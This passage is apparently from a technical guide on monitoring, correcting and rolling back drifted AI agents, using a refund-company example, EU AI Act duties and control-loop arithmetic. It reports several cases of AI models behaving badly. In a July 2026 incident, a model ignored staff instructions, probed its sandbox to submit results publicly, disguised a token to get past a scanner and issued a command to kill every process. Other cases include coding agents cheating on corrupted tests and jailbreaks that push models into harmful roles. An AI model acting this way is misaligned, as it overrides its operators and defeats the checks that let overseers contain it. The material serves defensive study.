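Using all three corrections increased computing costs by 23% and the median completion time by 9%. In the simulation, 18.5% of the decline remained, whereas three independent corrections of this size would have left about 5%, so the corrections' benefits overlapped. Rath also warns that drift resumes after a correction if the causes of the drift continue.

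A test on real models gave a less encouraging result for reminders of this kind. *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens into long coding sessions, reminding the model that it is an AI assistant and giving one example of the required format. Compliance with four other format rules rose by 8.1 percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no reminder of the model's identity worked just as well. If the refund company tests a reminder of its policy, it should also test an equally long reminder about something else. Otherwise, it may attribute to the policy an improvement that any interruption would have produced.

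### Undoing what a drifted agent has done

Correcting an agent does not reverse its earlier actions. El Hamraoui and colleagues built a recovery system to address this problem. They place the onset of drift at the step from which a run no longer matches any acceptable run. Their system treats reads, which only retrieve information, differently from writes, which change something outside the agent. A write is irreversible if the agent has no operation that would restore the earlier state using only the information it has when recovery begins.

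Whether an operation can be reversed depends on the agent's permissions and records. If the agent overwrites a customer's address, it can restore the old one only if it kept a copy. If it pays money into a bank account, it usually can't take the money back. The company can make more operations reversible, for example by holding refunds above $100 for a day before paying them.

The recovery system uses a small language model separate from the main agent. Another program first identifies the step where the agent is suspected to have started drifting from its task. The small model works backwards from there, checking whether each step fits the task, and stops after several acceptable steps in a row. For steps that don't fit, it lists the changes the agent made and consults the affected applications' documentation to judge which are reversible. If the drifted steps only read information, it deletes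 the conversation from the start of the drift onwards and lets the agent try again. If the source of the drift is still there, such as a malicious email in the mailbox, it adds a warning to the restarted conversation. If the agent has changed anything outside itself, the small model sends the case to a person.

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications. They caused the drift by inserting an instruction to do a different task. The table shows their percentages as numbers of tasks completed. The small model was a trained version of Granite 3.3 2B, and the larger one was GPT-4o, except in the last row, where it was GPT-4o mini.

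| Source of drift and main agent | No drift | Drift, no recovery | Recovery by small model | Recovery by larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off, GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| Persistent, GPT-4o | 17 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Persistent, GPT-4o mini | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Rolling back clearly helped, since no agent completed a task without it. Differences of two or three tasks may be chance, because the same GPT-4o agent completed 14 tasks without drift in one experiment and 17 in the other. Before training, the small model recovered none of the one-off cases. The weaker main agent often ignored the warning after its restart, which suggests that rollback works less well when the cause is still present.

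These tests covered only drift in which the agent read information and changed nothing. The refund habit consists of payments, so this system would send every case of it to a person. The published procedure also starts at the suspected onset and examines only earlier steps, so if the onset is step 10 and the agent makes a payment at step 14, the payment is never checked. A company that adopts the method should start from the agent's latest step instead. It will also need another program to detect the drift first.

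### Holding an internal reading within a limit

A developer can change the model's activations while it writes instead of changing what the agent remembers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used those activations to compute a single number that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual role as an assistant. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters, such as a ghost, a bard and a consultant, and averaged the activations for each character. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant. The result is a direction, v, called the Assistant Axis, and the number is the component of the current activations, h, along v.

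Activation capping stops the reading from falling below a limit, τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading. Suppose v has length 1 and the limit is 10. If the reading is 13, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the reading is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6v to h, which raises the reading to 10.

Lu and colleagues chose the limit using readings from 912,000 samples in which the models answered questions either normally or in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these readings and found that the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. The 25th percentile is also about the average reading of an ordinary assistant answer, so the cap probably adjusts many harmless answers too. Capping a single layer was not enough, and the best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

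The main test used 1,100 prompts in which a jailbreak told the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A model that had given harmful answers 80% of the time would still give them about 32% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the best setting using these same tests, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

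They then replayed some longer conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping. In one of the originals, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama, which eventually encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested seeking contact with other people.

Capping probably wouldn't help with the refund habit. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, models moved far from their assistant role when users talked about their emotions or about AI consciousness, but stayed close to it when coding and writing. A refund agent that pays too much may still sound like an ordinary assistant. The reading also doesn't separate good characters from bad ones, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reading, so the reading reflects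 a passing state more than a lasting change in values.

Lu and colleagues also had not tested capping on agents, frontier models or models that reason before they answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the refund company's problem. They gave a coding agent built on Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. They used labelled records of earlier runs to find a direction that separates planning to cheat from declining to, and kept the agent's reading along it from rising above a set limit.

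The agent cheated on 27% of the corrupted tasks without intervention and on 3% or fewer with capping. Its success rate on the original tasks, 75% without capping, did not fall significantly. Adding a specially optimised vector at every step eliminated cheating in this test. Putting written principles against cheating in the prompt reduced it to 2%, and this method costs far less and works for companies without access to a model's activations. Meek and colleagues expect written instructions to weaken in long sessions, where software summarises the context and agents receive conflicting orders. That is plausible, but their main comparison doesn't test it.

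Their results come from one model and one main set of tasks, and a judge model supplied the labels. They also had to choose new limits when they moved from coding to ordinary questions. The refund company should therefore try a clearer written rule first, and ask its supplier about steering only if agents still break the rule in long conversations.

### Persona vectors and the side effects of training

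The Assistant Axis builds on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for one trait, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract the vector from a plain description of the trait, by taking the difference between a model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. A developer can then subtract the vector from the activations while the model writes. The subtraction is usually the same at every word, whereas capping acts only when the reading crosses a limit.

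A developer can also add the vector for the unwanted trait during training, which is called preventative steering. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training shifts the weights less towards it. The developer removes the vector after training. Chen and Arditi recommended this method in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025) because models kept their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

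A general knowledge test is a poor measure of safety, however. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). As they increased the strength of the vector in steps from 0 to 3, the models' MMLU scores and coherence hardly changed, but their willingness to answer harmful requests did.

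| Training data and model | Harmful requests answered without steering | With the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% |

These figures are from HarmBench, one of three safety tests that Tang and colleagues used. Steering against hallucination made all three models much safer on this test, yet hallucination itself stayed at 70% or more. Steering against sycophancy had small effects, and their direction varied between tests. For Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench result did not change, but on another test the share of unsafe requests the model answered rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due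 to chance.

Subtracting the vector during generation reduced both traits to below 6%, but Tang and colleagues applied it to the original models, which already showed much less of either trait. In one case, the subtraction also lowered the coherence of Llama's answers to 40%.

In the first column of figures, models trained on the hallucination data answered far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophancy data, even though both datasets came from the same method and were meant to teach one trait each. A refund company that tried to repair its model by retraining it on examples of correct refunds could likewise change how the model handles unrelated requests. It would need to repeat all its tests, not only those about refunds.

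A trait may also be hard to remove once training has instilled it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a group of persona directions during training reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task it was being trained on. Subtracting the component along those directions from the finished weights didn't reduce the misbehaviour, because that component made up only 0.3% of what training had changed. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits respond to steering and others resist it, but leaves open whether this pattern holds in other models or after further training. A supplier's model update could therefore make an existing steering vector useless, so the company should retest the vector after each update before using it again.

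### When the supplier stops the agent

The refund company may not always decide what happens, because OpenAI's monitoring of Astra can stop a customer's agent automatically. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent keeps working during the review. The agent may therefore complete an action before the system identifies a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo that action. To prevent a forbidden refund, the refund company needs its own check before each payment.

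OpenAI warns that a flag is a reason to review the agent's actions, not proof that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a rule. The system can also miss real problems, and OpenAI's guide gives no rate for false flags or misses.

Automatic stopping works only if OpenAI can recognise the next request as part of the same conversation, which depends on how the company's software preserves the context. If OpenAI can't, the company may receive an alert while the agent continues. An alert marked as paused means only that OpenAI registered a block, so the company must check its own records to see whether the agent stopped.

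When a request is blocked, the company's software receives a distinct error code. Many programs retry automatically after an error, but OpenAI tells developers not to retry after this one. The software should stop sending actions, save the records and ask the person responsible to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. In a refund case, the agent may have cancelled the order but not yet returned the money, so an employee has to finish or reverse the job.

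A false alarm can be more disruptive through the API than in OpenAI's own applications. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users of the applications can sometimes read the findings and let a paused agent continue. A conversation stopped through the API can't resume. For customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data, the system also can't give a detailed explanation. The refund company should keep a summary of each open case outside the conversation, so that staff or a new agent can take over.

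### Withdrawing a model and bringing it back

OpenAI also had to stop its own model for long tasks, mentioned earlier, and decide when to restart it. It described the model's failures in July 2026. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

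In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program reassemble them as it ran. It stated openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that judged each action separately could have missed the purpose of the sequence.

After pausing access and turning the incidents into tests, OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the model's entire sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no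 serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

This order of events is sensible, but the evidence that the repair works is limited. OpenAI does not say how many situations it replayed, and a test built from past incidents can't show how the model will behave in new situations. OpenAI's severity ratings are also questionable. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process on the machine that the model had permission to kill, and it did no damage only because it timed out. The refund company should rate such an event by what the agent tried to do, since the next attempt may succeed.

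The GitHub submission was also an irreversible write. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

The refund company can also bring an agent back in stages, starting with a low refund limit and a person checking each payment. If 3% of the agent's refunds were forbidden before the correction, it would have about a 5% chance of making 100 permitted refunds in a row even if the correction changed nothing. A few days without a forbidden refund are therefore not enough to justify restoring its old limit.

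### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these responses, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that handles shop refunds is probably not high-risk, but the loan agent in the earlier example probably is, because the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to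 health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the most serious cases. Neither article prescribes a composite score or a threshold. A lender could use a score as part of its monitoring, but it would also need a named person who can act on an alarm and records of what that person did.

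These duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Lenders that deploy agents should use some of the extra time to prepare a stop procedure. Article 14 requires that the agent can be halted in a safe state, so cutting it off halfway through a loan application would not be enough if that left the applicant with a decision that nobody had completed or could explain.

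## Automating correction and testing it

If a person has to approve every correction, a refund agent that has drifted may keep paying refunds for days. A program could restrict the agent within minutes of a low score, check the score again the next day, and then restrict it further or attempt a repair. This creates a feedback loop in which the program changes the agent's behaviour, which changes the score, which determines what the program does next. The loop can fail if the correction is too weak to contain the drift, or so late or strong that it overshoots.

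### A model of drift and recovery

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes an agent under continuous correction with one equation:

dD = (a − gD)dt + s dW

D is the agent's drift, a is the rate at which it would drift without correction, and g is the strength of the correction. dW represents random fluctuations, and s is their size. (a, g and s are the α, γ and σ of the earlier threshold formula.) The correction grows with D and balances a when D equals a/g. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains this kind of process, called an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, as a competition between a steady pull towards one level and random movements away from it. In the long run, D has an average of a/g and a variance of s²/(2g).

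Suppose that a is 0.2 per day, g is 0.5 and s is 0.3. The average drift is then 0.4, the variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A drift of 1 is two standard deviations above the average, so 2.3% of agents, or about 228 of 10,000, are above 1 at any time. Which agents are above 1 changes over time, because an agent's drift has a correlation of only 0.22 with its drift three days later. Over four months, most of the fleet would be above 1 on at least one day.

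The paper's design rule is that g should be larger than a, which keeps the average drift below 1. The example meets this rule easily, so meeting it is little guide to how many agents are in trouble. The rule is even less informative for the paper's own drift score, which gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of contract rules the agent breaks and 0.4 to how far its mix of actions has moved from a reference. That score can't exceed 1, so no real agent could be among the 228 that the bell curve puts above 1. The same curve gives 9% of agents a negative drift, which is equally impossible. The paper acknowledges the negative values but calls their share negligible, which is true only if the average is several standard deviations above zero. The company should replace 1 with a limit that it cares about and that the score can reach. At a limit of 0.7, the same numbers put about 1,590 agents over the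 limit.

The model also assumes that the push towards drift and the size of the random noise are constant, and that correction acts at once and in proportion to the drift. The push probably isn't constant for the refund habit, because each rewarded refund makes the next one more likely. If the push grows by 0.3 for each unit of drift, that growth cancels more than half of the correction, and the average drift rises from 0.4 to 0.2 / (0.5 − 0.3), or 1. If it grows by more than 0.5, the drift has no stable level. The agent that Shao and colleagues watched, which held steady for many rounds and then collapsed, looks more like drift with no stable level than like small fluctuations around an average.

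*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves what follows from the equation, but none of its experiments estimates a, g or s, so it does not test whether the equation describes how agents drift. It repeats results from the first paper, in which Bhardwaj reported that drift stayed below 0.27 over 1,980 sessions. Automatic recovery succeeded 17% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and always for the frontier models. Drift that levels off is consistent with the equation, but also with many others. A company could test the equation by switching correction off on some copies of an agent to measure a, then making other copies drift and timing their return. With g at 0.5, half of the excess drift should disappear in about 1.4 days. If it does, the company can check whether the variation between agents matches s²/(2g).

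### Delay and overshoot

In this equation the correction responds to current drift, and a stronger correction is always better. Doubling g to 1 would lower the average to 0.2 and leave fewer than one agent in 10,000 above 1. But a real program works with old information, because a weekly score averages seven days and reviewers' labels arrive even later.

Suppose the company corrects its agents once a day, using the measurement from the day before:

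D_(t+1) = D_t + a − gD_(t−1)

To find out how a disturbance develops, assume that it is multiplied by some number z each day. Substituting this into the equation gives z² − z + g = 0, so:

z = (1 ± √(1 − 4g)) / 2

When g is 0.25 or less, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and the disturbance shrinks smoothly. Above 0.25, the number under the square root is negative, so the drift swings back and forth around its average. The size of the swings is multiplied by √g each day, so they die out if g is below 1, stay the same size if g is 1, and grow if g is above 1.

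Swings in an agent's behavior matter most when errors in both directions do harm. Suppose a misleading memory raises an agent's approval rate for refund requests 10 percentage points above the correct rate. The table shows how far the agent's rate is from the correct one, and a negative number means that it refuses valid requests.

| Strength of correction | Day 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
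|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| g = 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| g = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| g = 1.2 | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 |

At g = 0.5 the agent reaches the right rate on day 3 and then refuses some valid claims for a few days, which the company may accept. At g = 1 it alternates indefinitely between paying too much and refusing too much every six days.

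If the program used the current day's measurement, swings would begin only above g = 1 and grow only above g = 2. With week-old measurements, swings begin at about 0.05 and grow above about 0.21, so the correction of 0.5 that worked well in the continuous model would make the fleet worse.

The arithmetic applies best to corrections that can be made larger or smaller, such as lowering a refund limit or adding more examples of good work to the prompt, as Rath's behavioural anchoring does when drift increases. Clearing a memory is all or nothing, and an agent's response to a new instruction is rarely proportional. The company can't calculate a safe g for these corrections, but it should still expect trouble if a program makes large corrections based on old data.

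### Damping the loop

One remedy is to use separate thresholds for starting and ending a restriction. Suppose an agent's true score is 80, right at the threshold, and its daily score varies with a standard deviation of 2. With a single threshold, the program starts or lifts a restriction every two days on average. If the program restricts the agent below 80 but lifts the restriction only above 84, a restriction lasts about 44 days on average. If the program mistakenly restricts an agent whose true score is 86, that agent gets its permissions back after little more than a day.

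This works only if the restriction doesn't itself raise the score. Once the program bars an agent from paying refunds, the agent can't pay forbidden ones, so its compliance score becomes perfect. The company should judge such an agent by the refunds it proposes to staff, or by how it handles staged cases.

Another remedy is a waiting period after each correction. Suppose the score is a seven-day average, an agent's daily result has been 72 for a week, down from 86, and clearing its memory restores it to 86. The score is then 74 the next day, 76 and 78 on the following two, and reaches the threshold of 80 on the fourth. A program that acted on the score daily would clear the memory three more times, deleting whatever the agent had learned about its open cases. It should instead wait seven days, until the score covers only conversations that took place after the correction. The waiting period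 should apply only to repairs, so that an agent can still be stopped if it does something plainly dangerous.

The company should also limit the size and number of corrections. The program might lower an agent's refund limit by at most a quarter per day. It might also repair no more than 100 agents a day across the fleet and then call a person, because hundreds of simultaneous alarms usually have one cause, such as a change to the judge. The program could still hold large refunds from every flagged agent for approval while it waits for that person.

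*Recursive Governance* shows why a fleet-wide limit is useful. In its design, only agents with a validated status may run. A drift alarm, a failure in an agent further up the chain, or a new version of the underlying model can change that status without human involvement, and the change spreads immediately to dependent agents. This may be reasonable for a bank with varied agents, but the refund company's 10,000 agents all use one model, so a single update by the supplier could halt the whole fleet.

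### Whether a program may loosen limits

There is a dispute over whether a program that restricts agents should be allowed to lift the restrictions itself. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* argues that it should not be. Autopilot, the part of RiskGate that adjusts its limits, can lower a limit, leave it unchanged or stop the agent, but only a person can raise a limit.

The main argument for this tighten-only rule is that an attacker who could loosen a limit could make an agent look healthy without changing its behaviour. RiskGate judges an agent by its margin, the share of a limit that is still unused. If an agent's mix of tool calls has moved 0.08 bits from the reference and the limit is 0.085, the margin is 0.06. An attacker who tricks the system into raising the limit to 0.16 increases the margin to 0.5, although the agent behaves exactly as before. The Moral Anchor System, whose threshold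 rises when people dismiss alerts, would be open to this attack. The paper also points out that someone who steals the credentials for an emergency override can weaken a company's defences while those defences still appear to be switched on.

Another argument is that only one of the two errors can be reversed. If the system restricts an agent too much, it blocks a legitimate payment, which a person can later approve, but if it restricts the agent too little, the fraud goes through or the data leaks, and nobody can undo that.

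The paper directs these arguments against Bhardwaj's behavioural contracts, which include automatic recovery, but it wrongly treats recovery as raising a threshold after a violation, which is what an attacker would want to trigger. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, recovery links each broken soft rule to a sequence of corrective actions. Hard rules have no recovery, and breaking one even once breaches the contract. If a refund agent breaks a soft rule about courtesy, for example, recovery might mean rewriting the message, while the standard for courtesy stays the same. Recovery is meant to keep an agent useful when it makes small mistakes, as any agent based on a language model will.

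The objection fails as stated, but the contracts have a loophole because they tolerate a soft violation if the agent complies again within a set number of turns. If that number is three, an agent can break the rule on three of every four turns indefinitely without breaching the contract. The company should therefore also limit the total share of turns on which an agent may break a soft rule. It should also check what the corrective actions can do, because an attacker who can't change a threshold might still trigger an action that sends a message or calls a tool.

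RiskGate doesn't fully follow its own rule either. The algorithm that selects its drift thresholds can choose a looser one if that has earned more reward. The paper describes this as a slow way to reduce restrictions that is compatible with the rule, but a program is still loosening a limit. An attacker who can influence which past decisions reviewers label as mistakes can also influence the threshold, though more slowly.

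Limits that only tighten also cause problems. Suppose a program checks each agent daily, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and cuts an agent's refund limit by 10% at each alarm. If nobody raises the limits, agents that started at $100 will have an average limit of $69 after a year and $33 after three, even if none of them drifted.

Human review prevents this only if the company has enough reviewers. At the same false-alarm rate, the program restricts up to 100 sound agents a day. If reviewers can release only 80 a day, the backlog grows until about 2,000 agents, a fifth of the fleet, are restricted.

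In RiskGate, tightening a limit can also trigger more tightening. Suppose an agent's measured drift stays at 0.05 bits and the program lowers the limit from 0.085 to 0.05. The margin drops from 0.41 to zero, which counts as crossing the limit and calls for another restriction. The paper acknowledges that the index can't distinguish real drift from the effect of its own interventions, and accepts this because the error is on the cautious side. It proves that the program always has a permitted action left, but this holds because stopping the agent is always permitted. Whether tightening can keep an agent working safely depends on an assumption about how fast the agent drifts, which the paper does not test.

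The claim that people can reverse excessive restriction doesn't always hold. In the paper's loan agent example, the harm is the restriction itself. By application 300, the system blocks 27.6% of applicants from a minority group and 12% of other applicants. A strict tighten-only rule could close this gap only by blocking more of the other applicants. In the paper, the program instead increases the penalty for false alarms relative to misses. The paper calls this a restriction, but it trains the algorithm to block less, which is a form of loosening and probably the right response.

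El Hamraoui and colleagues argue that a recovery system should correct reversible actions where it can and refer irreversible ones to a person, since handling every action the same way is either unsafe or needlessly conservative. The refund company can apply this to its limits. An agent that handles about 10 refunds a day could lose at most about $200 a day with a $20 limit, but about $20,000 with a $2,000 limit. The program could restore the $20 limit automatically once staff have approved, say, 100 of the agent's proposed refunds in a row, but never go above the level a person originally set. Only a person should restore the $2,000 limit, and each restricted agent should have a date by which someone must decide.

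### When corrections leave only hidden drift

Redwood Research has described a hypothetical scenario in which repeated corrections gradually lose their effect and leave behind the drift that detectors miss. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen even if no agent tries to hide anything.

Suppose 100 agents have drifted. The drift is easy to see in 90 of them, and the program catches 90% of these in each round. The drift is hard to see in the other 10, perhaps because the memory that caused it reads "be generous to loyal customers" with no reference to ratings, and the program catches only 10% of these in each round. Every agent it catches is repaired permanently.

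| Round | Drifted agents before correction | Caught and repaired | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 18% |

After three rounds, the number of drifted agents has fallen from 100 to about seven, nearly all of them with hidden drift. Alarms have fallen from 82 to 2, so the problem looks almost solved, but further rounds of the same correction will achieve little.

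In a working fleet, new agents keep drifting. If 100 drift before each round in the same proportions, those with hidden drift accumulate until they are half of all drifted agents at the start of a round, although they are only a tenth of new cases.

The outcome is worse if the correction itself makes drift harder to see. Baker and colleagues showed that training a model against a monitor can make drift harder to see in its written reasoning. Retraining on flagged cases applies the same kind of pressure, but clearing individual memories does not unless agents learn from one another which memories survive.

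Alarms would fall both in this scenario and if the corrections worked, so the fall isn't evidence for either. The company needs a measurement that the program doesn't use. In the earlier example, people who read 5,000 random conversations found about 32 forbidden refunds. Suppose alarms fell by 80% over six months. If readers then found about 6 forbidden refunds in a new random sample of the same size, the corrections would be working. If they still found about 30, the program would be removing only the kinds of forbidden refunds it can detect.

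The company can get a second kind of evidence by planting the same cases of drift every quarter. If the program catches fewer of them although nobody has changed the detector, the agents have probably become harder to read. If it still catches them all while readers keep finding violations, the more likely explanation is selection of the kind in the table, and the company needs a new detector more than a stronger correction. It should also compare the effects of an agent's first and third corrections. If the third has much less effect, the remaining drift probably has a different cause.

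### Planting drift to test the program

The company should test the correction program on agents it has deliberately corrupted before letting the program correct real ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises operators of agents to cause failures outside their live systems every quarter and check whether recovery works. This advice mainly concerns breakdowns, such as a tool that stops responding, but the method also suits drift. The company copies some agents and gives the copies simulated payments. It then gives some copies misleading memories and others faulty tools or altered instructions.

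A perfect result on a small test proves little. *Recursive Governance* planted drift in seven agents, and its monitor detected all seven. If the monitor missed 35% of such cases in the long run, it would still have a 5% chance (0.65⁷) of catching seven out of seven. The result therefore allows a miss rate of up to 35% at 95% confidence. For n planted cases, all detected, the highest miss rate that remains plausible is:

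1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted cases, all detected | Miss rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If the program misses one case, the company needs 93 instead of 59 to show a miss rate below 5%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* applies the same caution to one of its own simulations, noting that no occurrences in 200 runs would still leave a rate of up to 1.8% possible. (It uses a stricter two-sided interval. The formula above gives 1.5%.)

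These numbers apply to each kind of drift separately. If the company plants 10 cases of each of six kinds and the program catches all 60, it could still miss up to 26% of any one kind. The planted cases should also range from obvious to barely noticeable, because a program that detects an agent paying every forbidden refund may not detect one paying 3% of them. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of drift that someone thought to plant.

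The test must cover the correction as well as the alarm. For each planted case, the company should record how long the program took to respond, whether the forbidden refunds stopped, and whether the agent still pays valid claims. It should also plant harmless changes, such as a memory about a customer's preferred greeting, and count how often the program corrects those agents. If the program corrects none of 300 such agents, its rate of needless corrections is probably below 1%, but it could still needlessly correct up to 100 agents each time it checks the fleet.

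The program that repairs an agent must resist whatever misled the agent. El Hamraoui and colleagues make this their first requirement for a recovery system, because a malicious email that misleads an agent can also mislead the model that reads the agent's records to find the fault. The company can test for this by planting a memory that describes the unusual refunds as part of an approved promotion.

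Planted cases should pass through the same software as real ones. In an earlier version of Bhardwaj's software, the part that enforced a rule and the part that measured compliance stored the agent's state in different formats. The software enforced the rule correctly but counted it as broken when measuring compliance, so one contract produced two compliance rates, and neither part reported an error. Testing the detector alone would not reveal such a fault.

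### Introducing correction in stages

When the planted tests go well, the program can run on the live fleet without correcting any agents. It records every correction it would have made, and reviewers decide whether they agree. They should also check a random sample of the agents it would have left alone, since otherwise they will find false alarms but not misses. A few weeks of this will show how many agents the program would correct on an ordinary day and during a wave of kettle claims. But this stage can't reveal overshoot, because the program's decisions don't affect the agents.

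To find overshoot, the company has to let the program correct a small group, for example 100 agents with low refund limits. The company should choose them at random, because agents chosen for low scores tend to score higher later even without correction. The trial also has to last long enough. A loop at the edge of instability swings once every six days with one-day-old measurements, but about once a month with week-old ones. A two-week trial could end while the agents are still on their way down and look like a success.

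The company also needs to know whether the corrections cause agents to improve. When an alarm goes off, the program could randomly correct the agent or leave it in a control group. Suppose that a week later, 88 of 100 corrected agents and 80 of 100 uncorrected ones score above the threshold. Most of the flagged agents were sound and would have recovered anyway, so the correction accounts for at most 8 of the 88. Even that difference could easily be due to chance, though the same percentages with 500 agents in each group would be fairly conclusive.

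Leaving drifted agents uncorrected is acceptable only if they can't do much damage. The company can leave an agent's memory alone but have staff approve its refunds, which protects customers and sellers while still showing whether the drift goes away by itself. Staff must also approve the corrected agents' refunds, or the comparison would mix the effect of the correction with that of the supervision. The company should exclude agents that could do harm in other ways, such as those with access to bank details.

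Another copy of the agents' own model is a poor judge of whether a repair worked. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* had copies of one model, Mistral Small, do the same retail and financial tasks, including applying refund policies, without seeing each other's work, and scored the results with ordinary code. When at least one of two copies failed, both failed in 83% to 85% of cases. In comparable pairs where a different model replaced one copy, this overlap was 62% to 64%, partly because one of the replacements failed more often on its own. A different model is therefore a better judge but still far from independent, so people should also read a sample of the repaired agents' conversations.

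As the program expands to more of the fleet, the company should leave a small control group of agents uncorrected wherever that remains safe. A model update can change how agents respond to a correction, and without a control group the company might not notice that the correction has stopped working.

Staff also need a way to stop the program that is separate from the way they stop the agents. If the program starts clearing hundreds of memories because the judge has changed, they should be able to halt it without cutting off every customer. The company also has to decide in advance what happens to an action when its check fails to run. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* distinguishes systems that block the action from those that allow it, and recommends recording it as unevaluated in either case. If the software counted unchecked refunds as permitted, a broken checker would raise the score.

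The manual stop needs testing too. AWS recommends setting a target recovery time for each type of failure and comparing it with the actual recovery time. Every quarter, the refund company could freeze the correction program in a copy of the live system and have the night shift stop the fleet there. The stop should work even with the program frozen, and it will if staff can revoke the agents' access at the payment provider, because the agents then can't pay refunds.
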